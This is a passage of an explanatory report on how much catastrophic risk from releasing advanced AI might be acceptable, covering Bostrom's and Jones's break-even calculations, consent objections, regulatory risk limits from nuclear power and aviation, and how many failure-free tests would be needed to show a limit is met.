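Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher figures. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, considers the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once therefore raises life expectancy if

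(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The break-even probability is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%. Discounting matters too: at 3% a year, the same assumptions bring the 97% down to about 44%.

The 97% compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's timing model adds the option to wait while safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting has a cost, because 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. Setting the two against each other, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

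(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the annual death rate before launch (2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, society should launch once the risk is down to 69%. If it removes 10% a year the figure is 19%, and at 50% a year it is 3.4%. The model thus tolerates the most danger when safety work is going badly, because further waiting would achieve little.

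Bostrom also adds safety tests. The system's risk is unknown at first, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would therefore pass four tests out of five on average. Even these weak tests raised expected welfare in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. In one scenario, they delayed the launch by about 14 months on average and cut the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they brought the launch forward by two years and raised the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results made waiting seem less worthwhile. A decision-maker who minimizes expected loss may therefore respond to testing by releasing sooner, at a higher average risk.

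Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy, but offers a tentative summary: develop the capability quickly, then be ready to pause before full deployment. In most of the scenarios, that pause lasts from a few months to a few years, because researchers can learn the most once they have the actual system to study. Binder's earlier model, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), was more cautious, but Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

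### What this means for testing

These break-even probabilities would lead to very different amounts of testing. Suppose the chance that an AI system causes extinction starts at 10%. For comparison, Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Suppose also that each round of testing has the error rates from the worked example. Passing one round lowers the probability to 2.4%, passing two lowers it to 0.55%, three to 0.12% and four to 0.03%.

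| Assumptions | Break-even probability or limit | Passes in a row before release is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97% | 0 |
| Jones, γ = 1.01, 10% growth | 35% | 0 |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth and longer lives | 29% | 0 |
| Jones, γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 1 |
| Jones, γ = 3, 10% growth | 1.9% | 2 |
| Jones, γ = 3, infinite consumption, less discounting | 0.9% | 2 |
| The worked example's acceptable-risk limit | 0.1% | 4 |

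Testing can still be useful when the last column shows zero. A flag would raise the probability from 10% to 47%, which would reverse the decision to release in the second and third rows. Where the break-even probability is 97%, even two consecutive flags would not reverse it, because they would raise the probability only to 88%.

The required number of passes varies much less than the break-even probability does. Each pass divides the odds of danger by 4.5, so a hundredfold stricter standard needs only about three more passes. Uncertainty about γ therefore matters less, but only if the rounds are independent, as the worked example assumes. If they aren't, further testing may be unable to reduce the probability of danger from 5% to 1%.

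Economists use both γ = 1 and γ = 2, and nobody knows whether AI will double life expectancy. A developer that wants to release can assume a low γ or a medical breakthrough and get a break-even probability above its estimate of the risk, and one that wants to stop can choose assumptions that justify stopping. An outside reviewer would need to see the whole range of results, and above all whether the decision changes within it. If release is the better choice at γ = 1 but not at γ = 2, arguing about γ probably won't settle the decision, but more testing may, by moving the estimated risk outside the disputed range.

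### Consent, fairness and future people

Even if everyone agreed on the inputs, a cost-benefit calculation would face moral objections, the first being that almost none of the people at risk have consented. An Anthropic engineer who resigned in 2026, quoted by Newport, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. If that right were absolute, it would forbid almost any activity, so Hansson allows exceptions where the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Adding up expected benefits cannot establish that this condition is met, because the total may be large even if some people only lose.

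Consent also matters because the experts may be wrong. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that for a non-expert this possibility may be the dominant part of the risk. For example, a member of the public could accept all of Jones's economics and still refuse the gamble because the 1% and 2% are made up.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. One reader complained in the comments that the analysis left out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient would normally make the final decision but may still want to know the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a developer the authority to act on the result, because the developer in this comparison is the surgeon and the patients are about eight billion people who disagree.

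They disagree partly because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption and so may accept more risk than rich people. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving priority to the worst-off would therefore favour launching sooner, although one might expect an objection about fairness to favour delay.

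The more serious problem is that both calculations add up expected life without regard to who gets it. In Bostrom's simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Few people would find the second outcome acceptable. Bostrom has since said that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and the later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see these differently, and that their view could justify stricter cut-offs. Neither calculation covers how companies or countries would share the profits from AI.

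The calculations also differ in how they treat future generations. Bostrom's paper leaves them out, and another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are one part of a plausible moral view and worth studying separately. He did not defend them as the whole of it, so by his own account the 97% figure cannot settle the decision alone.

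Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving future people full weight would require reducing existential risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, a policy democratic governments could not adopt. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and Jones's estimates for the present generation support the same conclusion.

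Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism. According to this view, the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever experiences it. If AI systems could be conscious and much happier than people, human extinction might then count as a small loss or even a gain. Hendrycks concludes that a small group with unrepresentative values should not be allowed to gamble with everyone's future.

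This objection does not apply directly to the calculations above, because Jones counts only human welfare and Bostrom's paper sets aside the moral status of digital minds. But the objection identifies an assumption that could raise the acceptable risk of human extinction almost without limit. Hendrycks's evidence that such views affect decisions is weaker. It consists mainly of public statements, personal and professional ties, and one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It includes no release decision made on these grounds.

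### What delay costs

The main reply to all these objections is that refusing to launch also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. On this view, people who would die during a delay have not consented to it either, and many are among the worst-off. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could increase the danger, for example by moving development to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. A leading developer that uses part of its lead for extra precautions would avoid many of these problems.

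The argument against waiting indefinitely is strong, but Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, using the actual death rate in Bostrom's formula lowers the risk level at which launching soon is best from 19% to about 6%. The model also assumes that deaths fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, whereas new treatments usually need trials and years of distribution.

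A developer considering another month of tests can make a simpler comparison between the lives lost to the delay and the lives the tests are expected to save. About 5 million people, or 0.06% of the world's population, die each month. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, and only existing people count, the delay saves more lives than it loses in expectation if the tests are expected to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. If the model would save far fewer lives, the tests need to lower the risk by proportionally less.

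## Where does an acceptable-risk limit come from?

A cost-benefit calculation produces an acceptable level of risk, which rises and falls with the estimated benefits. By contrast, somebody has to choose an acceptable-risk limit beforehand. Nobody could comply with a limit of zero, and any limit above zero needs a justification. Regulators in other industries have justified their limits in several ways.

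### Why the limit cannot be zero

Philosophers have studied this problem for absolute moral rules, such as a rule against ever killing an innocent person. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) asks how such a rule applies when nobody knows whether an act would break it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the question to any view on which one consideration outweighs another, whatever the amounts of each. An acceptable-risk limit has this structure because no benefit can justify exceeding it.

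The rule needs a cut-off, somewhere between zero and certainty, for how likely an act must be to break the rule before it is forbidden. Huemer points out that forbidding every act with any chance of breaking the rule would forbid almost everything, since almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. For example, anyone may have forgotten a promise made years ago, so a person who must never risk breaking a promise can hardly act at all. If only acts certain to break the rule were forbidden, the rule would hardly ever apply.

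A zero limit on the risk of AI catastrophe would fail in the same way. It would forbid every release, and it might also forbid withholding a careful developer's model, if that left the market to a more dangerous one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly told the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (HSE, 1988) that there is no such thing as "nil risk", because even people who stay at home run the risk of a house fire.

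### Arbitrary cut-offs and split risks

A cut-off above zero can seem arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be perfectly acceptable and a 28% chance strictly forbidden. Tarsney answers using stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose keeping a duty is better than any ordinary outcome and breaking it is worse than any. In the simplest cases, the safe option then dominates once the chance of breaking the duty reaches 50%.

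There is a reason for that cut-off, but it is far too high for serious harms. Tarsney accepts that a judge shouldn't feel free to punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and leaves room for stricter principles. No regulator would accept a 49% chance of catastrophe either, and the argument doesn't support any particular lower figure.

A cut-off can also give different answers about the same risks, depending on how they are grouped. In Smith and Jackson's example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier above it. The moral rule allows killing an attacker but never an innocent person, and either skier may be innocent and unaware of the danger. Suppose the cut-off is a 10% chance of innocence, and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent. The rule then allows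 shooting either one. But shooting both carries a 17% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which is over the cut-off. The rule therefore allows killing both skiers with separate shots but forbids killing them with a single bullet, even though the risk is the same.

A developer could exploit the same gap. A model with a 0.15% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a limit of 0.1%, but if the developer splits it into two products with half the risk each, both pass. Risks also add up without deliberate evasion. If the world's developers release 20 models a year, each exactly at the limit and with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2% a year and 18% over a decade.

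The limit could instead apply to the total risk from all acts, but Huemer argues that this makes the rule absurdly strict when there are many acts. Even if courts convicted people only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person over millions of trials would still exceed the limit. It is also unclear whose acts should count. If only a juror's own past verdicts count, two juries could need different standards of proof for the same evidence. If everyone's verdicts count, the standard rises with every trial. Under a similar cap on AI risk, how much risk one developer could take would depend on what its rivals had already released.

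Limiting the risk to each individual doesn't work either. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in more than one way and must not give any innocent person more than a 10% chance of dying. This rule forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but it permits destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying, even though a million people are certain to die.

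Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves that the grouping problem affects any rule that judges an act by whether its own risk exceeds a fixed limit, though some other kinds of absolute rule avoid it. Huemer's solution is to give the forbidden outcome a large but finite weight, W, so that a probability p of causing it counts as p × W. This is essentially the expected-loss rule.

An acceptable-risk limit can be useful even if its exact value is arbitrary, as speed limits are. The grouping problem is more serious, because a limit of 0.1% means little unless it is clear whether it covers one release or all of them, and one year or ten. Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying the releases and the period.

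### How other industries chose their numbers

Koessler and colleagues found three main methods for setting acceptable-risk limits in other industries. Regulators can look at the risks that people already accept, copy a limit from elsewhere, or weigh harms against benefits.

The first method relies on revealed preferences, which are the priorities people show through their behaviour. The engineer Chauncey Starr made it famous in 1969 by comparing the risks and benefits of everyday activities. He estimated that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from those others impose on them. HSE made similar comparisons for Britain. Its figures for the yearly risk of death included 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend, 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed workers in industries such as mining, 1 in 1 million for a gas fire or explosion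 at home, and 1 in 10 million for lightning.

Comparisons like these helped justify the limits for nuclear power. As The Independent reported in *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*, HSE asked the industry to keep the yearly risk to the public below 1 in 10,000, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, and below 1 in 100,000 for new power stations.

The comparison with traffic gives a sense of scale, but it can't settle what is acceptable, because drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves. HSE also warned that the same probability of death from two hazards does not mean the same thing to everyone. For example, people seem readier to tolerate electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year, than something more insidious such as poisoning. Nobody knows which of these hazards the public would consider most like an AI catastrophe.

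American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators must show a yearly probability of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and of a large radioactive release below 1 in 1 million. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter.

In aviation, the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure came largely from accident records. According to European certification guidance, serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators didn't want new designs to do worse, so they set a ceiling of one in 10 million for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the ceiling equally among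 them, which gave one in a billion for each.

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large radioactive release | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |

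These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different things. A country with 100 reactors, all exactly at the American limit for core damage, would have one such accident per century on average. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for three hazards of rocket launches (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. An AI limit that covered only biological weapons would similarly need to be stricter than one that covered every kind of catastrophe.

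Most regulators copied their limit from another industry or country, according to Koessler and colleagues. This may be why so many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, 1 in 1 million a year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable probabilities range from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference.

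Few regulators have set a limit by systematically comparing harms and benefits. The main exception is shipping, where regulators calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this third method because no other industry offers comparable benefits, but revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits. A scientific discovery made with AI may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

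### The cost-benefit test between the British limits

Britain's two limits for nuclear power are 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE calls the risks between them tolerable, meaning that people will live with them for the sake of the benefits, provided somebody keeps them under control and reduces them when possible. The operator has to make these risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

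The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates the industry, explains this test in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (ONR, 2024). An operator must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. It can leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In symbols, the operator must adopt the measure unless

cost > D × (reduction in expected harm),

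where D is a disproportion factor. If D were 1, this would be an ordinary cost-benefit test. ONR has no fixed formula for D, but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10, which came from evidence at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. ALARP is therefore a cost-benefit test weighted towards safety. Since most activities in the nuclear industry fall in the middle band, this test matters more in practice than either limit.

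We can apply the same weighting to the worked example if we treat withholding the model as a safety measure whose cost is the lost benefit. With D at 10, the $1 trillion harm counts as $10 trillion, which lowers the break-even probability to the example's 0.1% limit. A regulator could therefore make an expected-loss rule as cautious as a strict limit by giving harm more weight.

ONR doesn't always require this calculation. It first looks at whether the operator follows "relevant good practice", meaning established standards that ONR recognises as satisfying the law. Following those standards in the circumstances they were written for is often enough. AI has fewer established standards, so more would depend on the explicit comparison of costs and risks. Koessler and colleagues note that critics already find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution.

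The upper limit also has exceptions. Apart from legal limits on radiation doses, ONR's numerical targets are policy rather than law. ONR may let a facility operate above the limit if there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term, but it expects a plan to bring the risk down. Some stores of hazardous material, for example, would be no safer if the operator shut them down. This exception is hard to apply to new AI models, because the danger from release begins only when the developer releases the model. The nearest equivalent is the argument that a delay would help less careful competitors. ONR considers whether stopping work at one site would increase the risk at another when it makes its own decision, but it does not let operators use that argument to show that they have met their legal duty.

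### The price a limit implies

Like the fixed error rate in drug trials, a limit implies a value for the harm it guards against. Setting the break-even probability, B / H, equal to the limit, δ, gives

implied harm = B / δ.

In the worked example, the benefit is $10 billion and the limit is 0.1%, so the implied harm is $10 trillion, ten times the catastrophe's actual cost of $1 trillion. If the limit stays the same, the implied harm rises or falls in proportion to the benefit.

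| Benefit of release | Harm implied by a 0.1% limit | Equivalent in lives, at $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 billion | 10,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 100,000 |
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 1 million |
| $100 billion | $100 trillion | 10 million |

The same catastrophe has a different price in each row. To an economist this looks like a defect, because it misses cheap ways to reduce risk. Suppose one large model would bring a benefit of $10 billion with a 0.15% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, while ten smaller models would each bring $1 billion with a 0.09% chance of the same catastrophe. The limit forbids the large model and permits all ten small ones, which together bring the same benefit with six times the risk.

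A defender of limits could reply that a limit is meant to stop people from imposing a large risk on others just because they expect a large gain, not to put a price on catastrophe. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers people who live nearby and benefits people further away. The danger to a family living below the dam is the same whether the electricity is worth $1 billion or $10 billion, so it isn't obvious why the family should have to accept ten times the risk in the second case.

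Leaving the benefit out of individual decisions also means that the regulator doesn't have to judge each developer's claims about how useful its model is. Under the expected-loss rule, a developer could justify ten times the risk by convincing the regulator that its model was ten times as useful. The developer has an incentive to exaggerate, and usually knows more than the regulator about what the model can do. If the regulator considers benefits only when it sets the limit, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, it can still allow a higher limit for a whole class of valuable models.

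These are good reasons to have a limit, but they don't justify choosing ten small models over one safer large one. That problem comes from applying the limit to each release separately. With a yearly cap on total risk, a regulator could give the allowance to the most useful models, much as governments do with caps on pollution. This would bring back the question of how to divide the allowance among rivals. A simpler improvement is to also require every model to pass the expected-loss rule, which would at least block models whose benefits don't justify their risk, even when that risk is within the limit.

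Some regulators deliberately vary the implied price of a life to be stricter about larger disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 divided by N². The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in 1 billion for one that kills 1,000. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted number of expected deaths falls tenfold, so the implied price of a life rises tenfold. For an AI catastrophe that kills a million people, the formula would give a yearly limit of 1 in a quadrillion. No evaluation could come close to verifying that, so a formula that works for industrial accidents may be useless for much larger ones.

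### The case for and against limits on AI risk

Koessler and colleagues think the main advantage of risk limits is that they connect directly to what society cares about. A risk limit applies to the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold might restrict a model that is harmless in practice or allow a dangerous one. A risk limit also gives regulators a common scale for different dangers, so they don't accidentally tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates could provide this consistency without a limit, but a limit ties the estimates to a decision, which makes them harder to ignore.

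A fixed limit also requires developers to decide how much risk is acceptable before they know the result. A developer that has already spent a great deal on a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. A fixed limit leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas detailed rules could lock in today's methods. However, regulators need enough expertise to check developers' estimates.

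The most serious objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare by definition. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences. The risk of misuse is especially hard to estimate. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses numerical risk estimates for accidents but not for sabotage or theft, because an intelligent adversary, unlike faulty equipment, plans its actions. For those threats, it makes qualitative judgements about who might attack, what would attract them and how much damage they could do. Much of the catastrophic risk from AI involves deliberate misuse, so applying a single numerical limit to AI would go further than nuclear regulators have been willing to go.

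A limit may also distort the estimates. If a developer can release a model when the estimated risk is 0.09% but not when it is 0.11%, it has a strong incentive to find a method that gives 0.09%. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking each about only one part of the problem. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much the model helps with forming the idea, acquiring the materials, producing them in quantity, preparing the weapon and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the final figure.

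Another objection is that people can use AI for almost anything, so a developer cannot foresee every consequence and shouldn't be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same difficulty whenever they decide who is liable for an injury, and that regulators can define which harms are in scope. For instance, regulators might include attacks that use the model but exclude job losses. A further objection is that setting the limit means deciding how much to value a life, how much future generations matter and how cautious to be under uncertainty, and people will disagree about these questions. But developers already answer them implicitly whenever they release a model.

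Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, limits should inform decisions without determining them. A model that exceeds a limit might trigger further tests, as well as a report to the company's board or the regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. When a developer uses a risk limit to set its capability thresholds, it could keep a threshold that seems too lenient if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capability is very beneficial.

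This advice is sensible when the numbers are unreliable, but it gives up part of a limit's appeal. If a developer can exceed the limit because the benefits are large, it is in effect following the expected-loss rule with an extra review. It can also decide after the fact that the risk is acceptable, which the limit was supposed to prevent. How much the review restrains the developer therefore depends on who conducts it. A regulator with a veto can treat the limit as advisory and still restrain the developer, but a developer reviewing its own decision may not be restrained at all.

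### Numbers for AI

More recent proposals are clearer about who should set a limit than about what it should be. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first choose an acceptable probability of failure and define the conditions in which the system will operate. Statistical tests would then estimate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. They argue that choosing the number is a value judgement, which should be separate from the engineering work of checking whether the system meets it. They also find that no major regulatory framework for AI defines acceptable risk as a number.

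Their method is designed for narrow systems, and they demonstrate it on automatic braking for vehicles. The tests measure how often small random changes to an input produce a wrong answer, and do not cover deliberate attacks. A number chosen for this purpose would be little help in judging whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon. The division of labour would still be useful for frontier models, since it would prevent the people who estimate the risk from also deciding how much is acceptable.

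Limits from other industries can at least show the range of possible answers. A 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people, roughly the $1 trillion harm in the worked example, gives each person a risk of about 1 in 80 million a year if it is spread evenly over the world's population. That is far below Britain's "broadly acceptable" level for nuclear power. But the 0.1% chance is a thousand times the most lenient limit in the range for accidents that kill 1,000 people, and this catastrophe would be a hundred times larger. An AI limit would need to cover total harm as well as individual risk because, as in Huemer's example of the cities, a limit on individual risk can miss a disaster whose victims are a small share of a very large population.

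If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the risk to each person is the probability that it happens. A 0.1% yearly chance would then be ten times Britain's upper limit, and a developer would have to bring it below 1 in 1 million to reach the broadly acceptable level. The strictest of Jones's break-even probabilities in the previous section was 0.9%, but it was for a single gamble with very large benefits, so it isn't directly comparable to these yearly limits. Still, nuclear regulators set far stricter limits than most of these economic models produce.

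A limit also needs an agreed definition of catastrophe and an agreed baseline, and developers have agreed on neither. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that developers generally focus on severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, but have no standard numerical definition. A baseline fixed in the past can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors are less strict. A rising baseline lets total risk climb with each release, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

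The Forum accepts that deciding on acceptable trade-offs requires public discussion, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits. In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines), government agencies usually define acceptable risk, and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan found that AI still relied mainly on companies to govern themselves.

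The British nuclear limits came from a more public process. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that HSE should publish guidelines for people to debate. HSE did so in 1988 and published the comments it received. A second public inquiry, into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point, then examined the guidelines closely, and HSE issued a revised version in 1992. HSE said that the final judgement was for the people who have to bear the risk, and that the experts' role was to give them the best possible advice.

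## What must testing show before a limit counts as met?

A limit of 0.1% applies to a model's true risk, which nobody can observe. A regulator therefore also needs a standard of proof that sets how strong the evidence must be before a developer may treat the risk as below 0.1%. The same test results can meet one of the two common standards and fail the other.

### Updated probabilities and confidence bounds

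Under the simpler standard, the developer may release the model once the probability of catastrophe, updated by Bayes' theorem on all the evidence so far, is no more than 0.1%. In the worked example, this probability starts at 0.5% and falls to 0.11% after the model passes one round of testing. The expected-loss rule permits release at that point, but the limit requires a second round. If the model passes again, the probability falls to 0.025%, which meets the limit.

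If the developer runs the extra round and abandons the model when it produces a flag, it loses about $1.1 billion in expected value compared with releasing the model after it passes the first round. Delay costs $1 billion of this. The rest arises because abandoning safe models after false alarms loses slightly more than catching unsafe ones saves. In return, the chance of releasing an unsafe model falls from 0.11% to 0.02%.

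The other standard is an upper confidence bound. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, results this good would occur at most 5% of the time. This calculation needs no prior. In the example, an unsafe model passes one round 20% of the time and two rounds 4% of the time, so two passes rule out an unsafe model with 95% confidence.

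Both standards require two passes here, but they agree only because the prior is 0.5%. A developer whose prior is 0.1% meets the first standard without any tests and still needs two passes for the second. A developer whose prior is 80% also reaches 95% confidence after two passes, but by Bayes' theorem its model still has a 16% chance of being unsafe, so "95% confidence" does not mean a 5% chance that the model is unsafe.

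The updated probability is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but someone has to choose the prior, and a developer has an interest in a low one. A confidence bound needs no prior, but it leaves out everything people knew before the test. If the developer chooses the prior, the bound seems the safer standard.

### How many failure-free trials a limit requires

Evaluators rarely know a test's error rates as precisely as in the example. More often they run a system many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. Suppose they run n independent trials and see none. If the true probability of failure per trial were δ, the chance of this result would be (1 − δ)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below δ, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

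n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ) ≈ 3 / δ.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − δ) is close to −δ when δ is small. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact requirement at 95% confidence is 2,995 trials with no failures. Raising the confidence to 99% increases that to 4,603 trials. If one failure occurs, 95% confidence requires 4,742 trials.

A system has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. A system whose true failure rate is half the limit would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000.

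These figures are for a single use, but a limit on release covers every use of the model. If the model gets N uses and each causes a catastrophe with probability q, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Keeping this below a limit δ requires q to be at most about δ / N. For a limit of 0.1% over 100 million uses, q can be at most about 1 in 100 billion, and demonstrating that takes about 300 billion failure-free trials.

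| Uses covered by a 0.1% limit | Highest failure probability per use | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

The developer needs about 3,000 trials for every use the model will ever get, so the trials would always far outnumber the uses they were meant to justify.

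### The impossibility arguments

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, which regulators had derived from accident records, came to apply to systems that depend on software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A system exactly at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than 10 copies.

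Engineers also hoped to extrapolate by fixing each bug as it appeared, plotting how quickly the failure rate was falling and projecting the line forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. For the first, the trend line implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the failure rate was low enough, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

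They identified an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but that engineers can test quickly, where enough testing may be feasible. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system handles one input a day, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. But someone also has to check whether each output is right, which often takes longer than running the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using updated probabilities. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

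t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is therefore an even chance of another 1,000 without one. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion hours without a failure.

For the AI model, the same formula puts the updated probability of a catastrophe in the next 100 million uses below 0.1% only after about 100 billion trouble-free trials, a third of what the confidence bound requires. Releasing the model gradually doesn't avoid the problem, because after 1 million trouble-free uses the formula gives only a 1% chance of getting through the next 99 million without a catastrophe. Few people would be that pessimistic, because they know more about the system than its record of failures.

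Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked what else could justify confidence, and found each source of evidence weaker than it looks. One source is a developer's track record. If a method has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For an AI developer with 20 releases and no catastrophe, that probability is 95.5%, which leaves a 4.5% chance of disaster. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would take 998 such releases. The calculation also applies only if the next model resembles the earlier ones, and the danger of a more capable model lies in how it differs from them.

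Redundancy is another source of evidence. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But in experiments, separately written versions of the same program tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If the second safeguard misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the first, the pair misses one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helped, but nowhere near enough.

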